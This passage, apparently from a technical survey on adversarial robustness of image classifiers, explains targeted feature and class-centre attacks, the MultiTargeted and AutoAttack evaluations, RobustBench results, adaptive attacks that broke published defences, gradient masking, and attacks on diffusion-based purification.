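The attack also remained largely effective when the victim fine-tuned the encoder together with the new classifier. The average success rate stayed above 99% for five of six encoders and was 84% for the sixth. Lei and colleagues attribute this to how little fine-tuning changes an encoder that has already converged. Transfer to an encoder with different pre-training was less predictable, with success rates from under 4% to nearly 100%.

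The choice of distance made a large difference. With Euclidean distance, the attack's success rate on the CIFAR-10 task was at least 99.98% for all six encoders. With cosine distance, it was 100% for three encoders, 11% for one and zero for two. Chance would give 10%, so where the rate was zero, the altered pictures were probably all assigned to some other class. Lei and colleagues suggest that cosine distance does not capture changes in the size of the features.

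These high rates are less impressive than they look, for two reasons. Lei and colleagues do not give a figure for the perturbation budget, so the rates are hard to compare with those of other attacks. The attacker also chooses a threat image rather than a target label, and the attack counts as a success if the altered picture and the threat image receive the same label, whatever it is. If the threat image shows a spider and the victim's task has no spider class, the attacker cannot know in advance which label the altered picture will get.

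### When one mean represents a class badly

Suppose that the images of one class form two equal groups, with features around (0, 3) and (0, −3), and that the features of another class lie around (0, 0). The mean of the first class is then in the middle of the second, so an attack that aimed for the first class and reached its mean exactly would produce the second class's label.

If the network classifies every averaged picture correctly, it also assigns their mean to the target class when the features come from the layer just before the logits. Each logit is a linear function of these features, so its value at the mean is the average of its values for the pictures. The target's logit is the highest for every picture, so it is also the highest at the mean. In earlier layers, the rest of the network is not linear, so this guarantee no longer holds. Averaging there also blurs the positions of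 things in the pictures. Both are good reasons to use class centres just before the logits and something else in earlier layers.

Even at the last layer, a mean can be untypical of its class. Setting $h$ to zero in the earlier identity for squared distances shows that the squared length of the mean equals the average squared length of the features minus their spread. If the features have an average squared length of 100 and a spread of 36, the mean has a length of 8, compared with about 10 for a typical picture. An attack aimed at the mean then makes the features shorter than those of natural pictures, which lowers the target's logit. In a collapsed network, the spread is close to zero and the problem disappears, but the features of new pictures do not collapse this way.

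One remedy is to use several centres. *Adaptive-Gravity* (2022) describes a defence that assumes one centre per class, but notes that the K-means algorithm could supply more by splitting each class into clusters. An attacker could do the same and aim at the centre of the nearest cluster. With more clusters, each centre is more typical of the pictures in its cluster, but is an average of fewer pictures. If every picture is its own centre, the attacker is again choosing a guide.

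A class can also vary a lot in one feature and hardly at all in another, in which case missing the centre by one unit matters more in the second. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by scaling each direction by the spread of the class, and the mean is still the best single representative under this distance. A defender can instead train the network towards well-separated centres fixed in advance, as the Max-Mahalanobis centre defence does.

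The Feature Distribution Attack of Inkawhich and colleagues does not need a class centre. Because it relies on trained classifiers, its target can be a region of almost any shape, including two separate groups. The attack only has to enter this region, not reach its middle. However, training the classifiers takes more work than finding a class centre, which requires only one pass over the images and an average.

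## How well do adversarially trained models resist when the attacker has the model?

To check whether adversarial training has worked, testers use the network's weights to search for any change to the input that stays within the perturbation budget and causes an error. Targeted attacks are one of the best ways to run this search, even though any wrong label counts as an error.

### One attack per wrong class

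For each picture, the tester runs a targeted attack towards every wrong class in turn and counts the picture as broken if any of them succeeds. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, named this method MultiTargeted. With true class $y$ and wrong class $t$, each attack maximises the difference between two logits:

$$z_t-z_y$$

An untargeted attack with the margin loss maximises $\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y$ instead, so it always follows whichever wrong class currently scores highest.

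Following the leader can end in a dead end. Suppose the attacker controls a single number $x$ between −1 and 1, the true class is 0, and

$$z_1-z_0=0.8x-1,\qquad z_2-z_0=-1.2x-1$$

The model can never predict class 1, because that class's difference peaks at −0.2, when $x=1$. It predicts class 2 at $x=-1$, where that class's difference is 0.2. An untargeted attack that starts at a positive $x$ increases class 1's difference, which is the larger one there, and gets stuck at $x=1$. It fails half the time with one random start and a quarter of the time with two. Two targeted attacks, one for each wrong class, always find the error.

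Gowal and colleagues use a similar example and then test the idea on a million random linear classifiers with three classes. When an error existed, untargeted projected gradient descent with two starts found it 96.16% of the time. When only one of the two wrong classes was within reach, the rate fell to 92.39%. MultiTargeted found every error. A good defence leaves few wrong classes within reach, which is when an untargeted search is most likely to miss an error.

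If the network is linear within the budget, MultiTargeted provably finds the best possible attack with one run per wrong class. Each difference $z_t-z_y$ is then a linear function of the picture, so gradient ascent reaches its highest value from any starting point. The largest of these differences, by contrast, can have several separate peaks.

Deep networks are only roughly linear, and how roughly depends on the network. Gowal and colleagues compared the gradients of the logits at many points around the same picture. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks behaved almost linearly there, but Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network did not. The attack results follow the same pattern. These are the accuracies that remained when both methods took the same number of gradient steps:

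| Network | Budget | Untargeted | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 0.3 | 88.21% | 88.43% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 0.031 | 53.70% | 53.07% |

MultiTargeted does only slightly better than an untargeted attack on CIFAR-10, and careful tuning mattered more. The public leaderboard for the TRADES network had listed an accuracy of 56.53% under a 1,000-step sign attack. A tuned untargeted attack with the same total number of steps, split over 20 starts, lowered it to 54.05%. On three of the four CIFAR-10 networks tested, MultiTargeted needed only the two highest-scoring wrong classes as targets to clearly beat the untargeted attack.

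### What a targeted rate says about robust accuracy

Let $r_t$ be the share of pictures that an attacker can push into wrong class $t$, and $U$ the share they can push into any wrong class. Then

$$\max_t r_t\ \le\ U\ \le\ \min\Big(1,\ \sum_t r_t\Big)$$

Suppose an attack on a CIFAR-10 network reaches each of the nine wrong classes on 8% of pictures. If it succeeds on the same pictures for every class, the untargeted success rate is 8%. If it succeeds on different pictures for each class, the rate is 72%. If the nine outcomes are independent, the rate is $1-0.92^9$, or about 53%. The same targeted success rate is therefore compatible with a robust accuracy anywhere from 28% to 92%.

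This gap can change which of two defences looks better. Xie and colleagues trained two ResNet-152 networks for ImageNet against attacks with random targets at a budget of 16/255. One had extra blocks that denoise the features, and it looked better under both random-target and untargeted attacks. When Gowal and colleagues ran MultiTargeted on both networks, they were about equally robust.

Their explanation is that the denoising network leaves fewer wrong classes within reach of each picture. This makes a random target harder to hit and an error harder to find, but a picture with one reachable wrong class still counts as broken. For example, if 40% of pictures are breakable on each of two ImageNet networks, both have a robust accuracy of 60%. If each breakable picture has ten reachable classes on the first network and one on the second, a random target succeeds 0.4% of the time on the first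 and 0.04% on the second.

### AutoAttack

Most tests of robustness depend on settings that someone has to tune for each new defence. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, put together a fixed test, AutoAttack, that needs no tuning. A picture counts as robust only if it survives all four of its attacks:

- APGD with cross-entropy, untargeted.
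- APGD with a targeted loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, also aimed at nine classes.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and queries the network up to 5,000 times.

The gradient attacks take 100 steps per run. Nine target classes cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of the 999 wrong classes on ImageNet.

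APGD starts with a step size of twice the budget. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. After halving, it resumes from the best picture it has found.

The targeted part maximises the targeted difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), the loss that Al-Najjar and Jelasity also used. Next to its untargeted form, it reads

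$$L_{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},\qquad L_{DLR\text{-}t}=-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{\pi_1}-\frac12(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})}$$

with $z_{\pi_k}$ again the $k$-th highest logit. The denominators differ for a reason. If the target ranked third and the attack used the untargeted denominator, the fraction would be $(z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3})/(z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3})$. The loss would then be −1 whatever the logits, and it would have no gradient.

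Multiplying every logit by the same factor leaves the ratio unchanged. So does adding a constant to every logit, because the constant cancels in each difference. For example, if the logits are 10, 8, 4 and 2, with the true class first and the target second, the targeted loss is $-2/(10-3)$, or about −0.29. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives $-200/700$, which is the same value, but it would make the cross-entropy gradient round to zero, as happened with defensive distillation.

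Croce and Hein examined a published CIFAR-10 defence for which almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero, so projected gradient descent had little effect. Dividing the logits by a constant, which does not change the predicted labels, made the attack much stronger.

Rescaled logits do not trouble the margin loss in an attack with sign steps, so there the more important difference between DLR and the margin loss is direction. With the same four logits, differentiating the targeted loss gives

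$$\nabla_x L_{DLR\text{-}t}=\tfrac1{49}\big(7\nabla_x z_t-5\nabla_x z_y-\nabla_x z_{\pi_3}-\nabla_x z_{\pi_4}\big)$$

whereas the margin loss pushes along $\nabla_x z_t-\nabla_x z_y$. DLR puts more weight on raising the target than on lowering the true class, and some of its push goes into lowering the runners-up.

### Output losses compared at equal effort

Croce and Hein ran the same attacks with each of the three losses on 43 defended networks. The table gives the average robust accuracy, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The fixed-step row shows the setting that most often did best, with momentum and steps of a quarter of the budget.

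| Attack | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, fixed step | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy loss with either alternative lowered the average by four points or more, while the adaptive step lowered it by one or two. Some of the 43 networks defend themselves by spoiling gradients, which probably widens the gap, but Al-Najjar and Jelasity's results showed that the gap remains on networks that rely on adversarial training alone.

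No single loss gives the strongest attack on every network. On individual networks, Croce and Hein found the margin loss up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) finds the margin loss the most reliable on average, though cross-entropy does better on some networks. Switching between cross-entropy and another loss within a run always gave a stronger attack than either loss alone. If a defence has been tested only with a cross-entropy attack, its reported robust accuracy is probably a few points too high, even if nothing is wrong with the defence.

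### Current robust accuracy

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on defended networks and also records any lower figure that another attack achieves. Its best CIFAR-10 network is a very large one, trained with 300 million additional synthetic pictures. The table shows it beside older and undefended networks and the leading results on other data:

| Data | Budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
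|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The ImageNet figures come from two papers. Bunzel (2026) surveyed the leaderboard in *VanillaBench* and lists Swin-L with MeanSparse as its most robust ImageNet network. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report the result for an adversarially trained Swin-L without MeanSparse in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They tested 1,000 images, which gives a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so the order of the two networks is not meaningful. The ImageNet and CIFAR rates are not comparable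 either, because the ImageNet budget is half the CIFAR budget.

Another reason to be careful with the MeanSparse result is that attacks adapted to MeanSparse have reversed its gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. MeanSparse is a step added after training that removes small variations in the features. On CIFAR-10, the best network with MeanSparse had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, which would have been the record, but an adapted attack lowered this to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the same network without MeanSparse. The same reversal happened to another CIFAR-10 network (68.94% with MeanSparse, 71.07% without) and to the leading CIFAR-100 network on RobustBench. It could well happen on ImageNet too.

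For networks that rely on adversarial training alone, AutoAttack's figures have held up much better. For eleven CIFAR-10 networks, the developers added MultiTargeted to AutoAttack in their own evaluations. According to RobustBench, this lowered robust accuracy by 0.01 to 0.13 points, or 1 to 13 of the 10,000 test images. The gap is bigger when the original test is weaker than AutoAttack. In Reznik and colleagues' figures, robust accuracy under 100 steps of projected gradient descent is 4.3 points higher than under AutoAttack for a ResNet-101 and 1.6 points higher for Swin-L.

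Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to almost 74% between the 2018 and 2024 conference papers, but more than a quarter of the pictures are still misclassified. Bunzel notes that the newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist elsewhere. He also found that the 30 ImageNet networks on the list were on average 8.5 points less accurate on unaltered pictures than ordinary networks of the same design. For CIFAR-10 the gap was 7.6 points, though many of those comparisons used a similar design because no exact match was available.

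RobustBench doesn't list targeted success rates, and few papers seem to report them for adversarially trained networks, but the leaderboard's error rates under attack set limits on them. The best CIFAR-10 network gets 26.29% of pictures wrong under attack. If AutoAttack found every breakable picture, each of those pictures has between one and nine wrong classes within reach, so the average targeted success rate over the nine targets lies between 2.9% and 26.3%. For Swin-L on ImageNet, the same reasoning gives a range of 0.04% to 37.7%, which is almost no information. The targeted success rate on such networks therefore has to be measured directly.

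### Matching features on a robust network

Sabour and colleagues found that on ordinary networks, an attacker can copy another picture's late features with a change too small to see. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues tried the same thing on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019). The network was trained on a version of ImageNet grouped into nine broad classes, against changes of limited Euclidean length. The attack minimised the distance between the last-layer features of the altered picture and those of a guide picture.

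With no limit on the change to the picture, attacks on the ordinary network produced pictures that still looked like the original, although their features nearly matched the guide's. Attacks on the robust network produced pictures that looked like the guide. Engstrom and colleagues then limited the change and recorded how close the features could get to the guide's. A small change was enough for a close match on the ordinary network, but on the robust network the features stayed far from the guide's until the limit was much larger than the one used in training.

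Part of this follows directly from robustness. Suppose the altered picture $x'$ still gets its true label $y$, while the guide $x_g$ belongs to class $t$ and its logit for $t$ leads its logit for $y$ by $m$. The last layer is linear, with weight vectors $w_t$ and $w_y$, so the features $\phi$ must satisfy

$$\|\phi(x')-\phi(x_g)\|\ \ge\ \frac{m}{\|w_t-w_y\|}$$

If the guide's lead is 6 and the weight difference has length 1.5, the features stay at least 4 units apart wherever the defence holds, so the attacker cannot match them closely. This inequality applies only up to the budget at which the defence holds, but Engstrom and colleagues found that matching features remains difficult well past the training budget. They conclude that two pictures may have to share visible content before a robust network gives them similar features.

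Sabour and colleagues had succeeded with random weights, which suggested that the architecture largely caused such close matches. Engstrom and colleagues' two networks had the same architecture but different training, so training can remove most of the effect.

Later work supports part of this account. In *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021) trained a simple generator to reconstruct images from features. It produced better reconstructions from a robust encoder's features than from a standard encoder's, so robust features seem to keep more of an image's content.

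It is more doubtful that robust networks therefore see as people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network agreed with people on about half of the pictures made with it. The average had to be 50%, because when two networks give opposite answers to a two-way question, exactly one of them agrees with any given person. The result does show that people did not consistently side with any of the four networks. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

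### Which loss suits a robust network?

Engstrom and colleagues measured distances between features and did not count how often the altered picture received the guide's label. An attack can succeed without matching the guide's features, because the picture only has to cross the boundary into the guide's class. How much the choice of loss matters therefore depends on how directly each loss moves the picture toward that boundary.

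The earlier example with two features can illustrate this. Class A has its centre at (2, 0) and class B at (0, 2), and the attack starts at A's centre. Suppose that the defence stops the features from moving more than 1.5 units in any direction:

| Loss | Pull at the start | Distance to the boundary | Reaches B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, $z_B-z_A$ | (−4, 4) | 1.41 | Yes |
| Distance to B's centre | (−2, 2) | 1.41 | Yes |
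| Distance to a guide at (1, 3) | (−1, 3) | 1.58 | No |
| Target logit alone, $z_B$ | (0, 4) | 2 | No |

When a defence lets an attack move the features only a short distance, the attack has to move them directly towards the target class. This would explain why robustness tests use differences between logits, even though the target logit alone works so well in transfer attacks on undefended networks. The example also suggests that a centre loss could match a logit difference on a robust network if the class centres line up with the last layer's weights, and that copying a single guide picture would usually do worse. Real features move more easily in some directions than in others, so the example cannot be used to estimate how large these differences are.

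AutoAttack contains no feature or centre loss, so leaderboard figures do not test the prediction directly, though they offer a hint. RobustBench credits several attacks with lowering AutoAttack's robust accuracy figure for a CIFAR-10 network, and describes none of them as a feature attack. This may only be because few people have tried attacking features.

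## Why do feature and centre losses break some defences that withstood gradient-sign attacks?

The clearest evidence for feature and centre losses comes from defences that do not rely on adversarial training alone. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. They got around every one, although nearly all of the original papers had included an adaptive attack. In three cases their attack matched logits, features or class centres. These attacks had full access to the model, and any wrong label counted as a success, although each loss aimed at one class at a time.

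### A detector that adds noise

Roth and colleagues' 2019 detector, *The Odds are Odd*, adds random noise to a picture and measures how the logits change. The idea is that noise barely affects the logits of a clean picture but changes those of an adversarial example a lot. Let $c$ be the class that the network predicts and $i$ any other class. The detector computes how far the lead of $c$ over $i$ falls, on average, when it adds noise $\delta$:

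$$\bar\Delta_{c,i}(x)=\big[z_c(x)-z_i(x)\big]-\mathbb E_\delta\big[z_c(x+\delta)-z_i(x+\delta)\big]$$

It rejects the picture if the fall exceeds a threshold for any class $i$.

Standard attacks fail this test in two different ways. Projected gradient descent with cross-entropy keeps increasing the wrong class's lead, so the lead becomes abnormally large and has a long way to fall. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change and stops just past the decision boundary, where a little noise pushes the picture back. These invented numbers show the pattern for a threshold of 3:

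| Picture | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Projected gradient descent | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Carlini-Wagner, smallest change | 0.1 | −5 | 5.1 |
| Logits matched to a clean picture | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Roth and colleagues had also tested an attack that uses expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image, but it had little success. According to Tramèr and colleagues, averaging makes the adversarial example more stable under noise, but the cross-entropy loss still makes the predicted class's lead over the other classes abnormally large.

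Their own attack picks a clean picture $x_t$ from another class and minimises

$$\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

The attack applies Sabour and colleagues' feature matching to the logits. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, it always fooled the classifier. The detector caught 17% of the altered pictures with one kind of noise and 10% with ten kinds, compared with the 71.4% claimed in its paper. Using more kinds of noise didn't help, because each extra test adds false alarms and the detector has to loosen its thresholds to compensate.

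When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the logit-matching loss over noise, the detector caught none of the adversarial pictures, so it rejected clean pictures more often than adversarial ones. Averaging over noise had failed with cross-entropy, so the choice of loss made the difference.

### A classifier built on another network's features

Another 2019 defence, a generative classifier, scores each class by how well a model of that class accounts for the picture. An encoder turns the picture into random hidden codes, and two decoders rebuild the picture and its label from each code. Each class's logit combines the error in the rebuilt picture, the error in the label and two measures of how plausible the code is. The CIFAR-10 version works on features from an ordinary pre-trained VGG network instead of on pixels. A detector then rejects pictures whose class probabilities are unusual for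 the predicted class.

Standard attacks could not reduce this classifier's CIFAR-10 accuracy to zero even at a budget of 25/255. Tramèr and colleagues compared the four terms and found that only the label error, a cross-entropy, differed much between classes. Projected gradient descent on that term alone, averaged over 100 hidden codes, reduced accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The detector caught only 20% of the altered MNIST images and 10% of the CIFAR-10 ones.

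Getting past the detector as well took another loss. Minimising the detector's own statistic was slow and did not work. Matching the decoded label scores to those of a clean picture from another class succeeded on 99% of CIFAR-10 pictures. Tramèr and colleagues then noticed a simpler option, which was to match the VGG features $\Phi$:

$$\|\Phi(x')-\Phi(x_t)\|_2^2$$

This attack succeeded every time at a budget of 8/255. The classifier and the detector both receive only $\Phi(x')$, so if $\Phi(x')$ is close enough to $\Phi(x_t)$, they treat the altered picture $x'$ like the clean picture $x_t$. The VGG network itself has no defence, and Sabour and colleagues had already shown that an attacker can easily match the features of such networks.

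The MNIST version does not use VGG features. Attacks on it succeeded about 90% of the time, and some of the failures were due to the classifier's randomness, which makes it mislabel about 10% of clean pictures. With the random codes fixed, projected gradient descent on the label error succeeded every time, provided it stopped as soon as the altered picture fooled the classifier and passed the detector. An attack could therefore avoid suspicious confidence by either matching features or stopping early.

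### The Max-Mahalanobis centre defence

Pang and colleagues' Max-Mahalanobis defence trains a network to place the features $g(x)$ of each class near a fixed centre, and then assigns a picture to the class with the nearest centre. For the usual attacks, the defence treats negative distances as logits:

$$z_i(x)=-\|g(x)-\mu_i\|_2$$

Tramèr and colleagues found that the largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200. A softmax gives each of the other classes a probability of about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$, which rounds to zero. As with defensive distillation, the cross-entropy gradient also rounds to zero, so a sign step has no direction to follow.

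Dividing the logits by a constant had largely solved this problem for attackers on distilled networks, but here it only reduced accuracy from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then dropped the softmax and minimised the squared distance to each wrong class's centre in turn:

$$\|g(x')-\mu_t\|_2^2$$

This reduced accuracy to below 0.5% on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon=0.031$.

The paper doesn't explain why rescaling helped so little, but the geometry may be one reason. Suppose ten centres are equally far from each other and all lie at distance $R$ from a common midpoint. For a picture at its own class's centre, the other nine centres are equally distant, so an untargeted cross-entropy attack pushes it towards all nine at once. The picture has to move a distance of $R$, to the midpoint, before its label can change. A targeted attack pushes it towards one centre, and it crosses the boundary after about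 $0.745R$. The untargeted route is about a third longer, although in practice small differences between the nine centres would soon make the attack favour one of them.

Croce and Hein attacked the same defence without a centre loss. At a budget of 8/255, their adaptive-step attack with cross-entropy left accuracy at 89.48%, four points below accuracy on clean images. With the targeted difference-of-logits ratio, accuracy fell to 0.00%. A centre loss was therefore enough to break this defence, but it wasn't necessary. Because the defence's logits are distances to the centres, an output loss that compares them without a softmax uses much the same information as a centre loss.

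### What matching controls

These attacks work by giving the defence the same evidence that it would get from a clean picture of another class. Let $s$ be any score that the defence computes from features $\phi$. If $s$ changes by at most $K$ for each unit of distance between features, then

$$|s(\phi(x'))-s(\phi(x_t))|\le K\,\|\phi(x')-\phi(x_t)\|$$

As the feature distance to the clean picture shrinks, the label, the confidence and any detection score based on these features approach their values for that picture. The attacker therefore doesn't need a separate loss term for each check, or even the check's formula.

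Adding a loss term for each check is awkward, as the original test of another detector shows. *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* proposes a detector that requires a picture to keep its label under noise, but also to lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attack to change that label within a few steps. The paper tested an attack with four loss terms, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that one term would dominate the others. They broke the detector by making a very confident adversarial example and mixing it with the original picture, using a binary search to find a mixture that passed both checks. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector caught none of the adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that matching features might also have worked.

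Matching a single picture's features does not directly change scores that the defence computes from something else. The noise detector in *The Odds are Odd* also uses noisy versions of the picture, so the attack had to average over noise to evade it completely. A detector that uses raw pixels or earlier layers could also detect differences that don't appear in the matched features. Against detectors, matching a class centre is riskier than matching a clean guide picture, because a mean can be untypical of its class and could itself look suspicious.

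Aiming at one class is sometimes enough to break a defence, without any feature matching. One defence gives each class its own adversarially trained detector and rejects a picture if the detector for the predicted class gives it a low score. The original attack needed to fool only one detector but tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors, so its loss could improve while it used perturbation budget on detectors that did not matter. Tramèr and colleagues first made the classifier predict a chosen class and then raised only that class's detector score. This reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. They recommend losses for which any improvement makes the attack more likely to succeed.

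Feature matching is likely to work less well on adversarially trained networks. Engstrom and colleagues found that small changes to an image cannot bring such a network's features close to those of another class. Tramèr and colleagues therefore think logit matching would probably fail against the noise detector if the detector used a robust classifier. They leave open how well that combination would resist a better attack.

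### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. The Max-Mahalanobis defence is a clear case. In Croce and Hein's tests, its accuracy was 89.48% under the cross-entropy gradient attack but 35.82% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. If the gradients were useful, the gradient attack should not have done so much worse.

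Attacks failed against *The Odds are Odd* because following the gradient of the cross-entropy loss produced overconfident examples, which the detector caught. The gradient was not masked, so projected gradient descent could already follow it, and a better optimiser would only have made the examples more overconfident. When a defence does mask gradients, the attacker may be able to keep the ordinary classification loss and repair the gradient.

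Tramèr and colleagues broke several other defences without using features or centres. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the original attack and under theirs:

| Defence | Problem with the original attack | What worked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, adversarially trained | Activations jump after tiny changes | Average the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies | 50.0% → 0.16% |
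| Error-correcting codes | Unstable arithmetic in the last steps | Remove those steps, use the margin loss and try all nine targets | 57% → under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Too few steps | Longer runs and an attack that follows the decision boundary | 48.4% → 0% |
| ME-Net, which deletes random pixels | No averaging over the random masks | Average 40 gradients per step | 35% → 15% |
| Mixup inference | Averaged finished perturbations | Follow gradients through the mixing step | about 57% → 43.9% |

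Only some of these defences mask gradients. The ensemble, for instance, withstood its original attack mainly because the attack used too few steps and made them too small. Mixup inference blends each picture with others before classifying it. Its accuracy under attack fell almost to the 42.5% of its adversarially trained base network, so it added very little protection.

An impossibly high reported accuracy can reveal gradient masking. The error-correcting defence had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. At that budget, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so a fixed classifier can be right for only one of the ten classes. If the classes are equally common, true robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%.

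A faulty attack can also look like gradient masking. The code for *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* left the sign function out of projected gradient descent. The attack succeeded on 8.5% of pictures with cross-entropy and on over 32% with the margin loss, a much larger gap than usual. Tramèr and colleagues note that the size of the cross-entropy gradient can range from about 1 to $10^{-5}$ or less, while that of the margin loss tends to vary by no more than a factor of ten. These differences would have mattered far less with the sign function.

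### Does training with a centre loss add robustness?

A class-centre loss can also be part of a defence. Agarwal, Nguyen and Schonfeld (2018), in *Improving Robustness to Adversarial Examples by Encouraging Discriminative Features*, add one to ordinary training:

$$L=-\log p_y+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|h-\mu_y\|_2^2,\qquad\lambda=1$$

Here $h$ is the picture's features just before the softmax layer, and $\mu_y$ is the centre of its true class, which training updates as the features change. The defence is meant to leave less room for adversarial examples by making classes tighter and further apart. It doesn't need adversarial examples during training.

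The reported gains are large. The table gives accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, first for ordinary training and then with the centre loss, averaged over five networks of each kind:

| Network | Projected gradient descent | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 8.5% → 27.6% | 9.0% → 47.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.8% → 29.3% | 0.0% → 59.6% |
| DenseNet-40 | 0.3% → 23.9% | 0.0% → 0.2% |

DenseNet-40 gains almost nothing, because robust accuracy depends on the strongest attack. Its 23.9% accuracy under projected gradient descent reflects the limits of that attack more than the robustness of the network. The other two networks could easily have a similar weakness that neither attack found. Agarwal and colleagues do not state the budgets for these attacks, so the results are hard to compare with those of other defences.

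Their results against a single-pixel attack, which needs no gradients, are another reason for doubt. The centre loss changed accuracy under this attack by about one point or less on CIFAR-10, and lowered DenseNet-40's accuracy from 57.1% to 51.4% on CIFAR-100. Large gains against gradient attacks and none against a gradient-free one would fit gradient masking, but this is only a hint because changing one pixel is such a different kind of attack.

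Agarwal and colleagues also combined the centre loss with adversarial training. For DenseNet-40, accuracy under the basic iterative method rose from 66.3% to 72.6% on CIFAR-10 but fell from 44.5% to 35.9% on CIFAR-100. They used the same method to make the training examples, so these tests don't show how accurate the networks would be under a different attack.

Nobody seems to have published an independent re-evaluation of these networks, but Croce and Hein re-tested two related defences. One is the Max-Mahalanobis defence, with and without adversarial training. The other, by Mustafa and colleagues, restricts where the hidden features of each class can lie. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with Mądry and colleagues' method for comparison:

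| Defence | Reported by its authors | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Mahalanobis | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Max-Mahalanobis with adversarial training | 55.0% | 57.07% | 43.50% | 43.48% |
| Restricted hidden features | 32.32% | 8.16% | 1.13% | 0.28% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.04% |

Neither feature-based defence had any real robustness without adversarial training. With it, the Max-Mahalanobis network was about as robust as Mądry and colleagues' network, though it is smaller and the comparison does not isolate the effect of its centres. Switching the attack's loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the Max-Mahalanobis network's accuracy by almost 14 points, but Mądry and colleagues' by only half a point. Training towards centres seems to have made cross-entropy attacks less effective without doing much to stop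 stronger attacks.

### Purification

Most recent purification defences use a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure, the standard example, adds enough noise to mask the attacker's changes and then runs the model to recover a clean picture. An attack on the full defence has to compute gradients through all the denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory, and the added noise makes every run different.

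In one shortcut, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the attacker runs the real purifier forwards but replaces it with a simpler function when computing gradients, often one that returns its input unchanged. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), this works fairly well for blurring and JPEG compression, which leave most of a picture intact. It works much less well for diffusion models, because they make larger, structured changes even to clean pictures.

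Testing only one purified copy of a picture is another problem. If each run has a 10% chance of producing an error, an attacker who can submit the picture ten times succeeds about 65% of the time. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that single tests underestimate this risk, and that averaging gradients over all runs can make an attack ineffective. Their own attack concentrates on the more vulnerable runs.

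Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found errors in the gradient code of earlier evaluations and corrected them. Their tests covered DiffPure and GDMP, which also uses the input picture to guide the denoising. These are the robust accuracies for 256 CIFAR-10 pictures at 8/255. A picture counts as broken in the third column if any of ten purified copies gives an error, and in the last column if the majority vote is wrong:

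| Purifier | Attack | Any of ten copies | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| DiffPure | Full gradients | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| DiffPure | DiffAttack | 15.63% | 39.45% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| GDMP | Full gradients | 7.03% | 16.8% |
| GDMP | DiffAttack | 3.91% | 14.45% |

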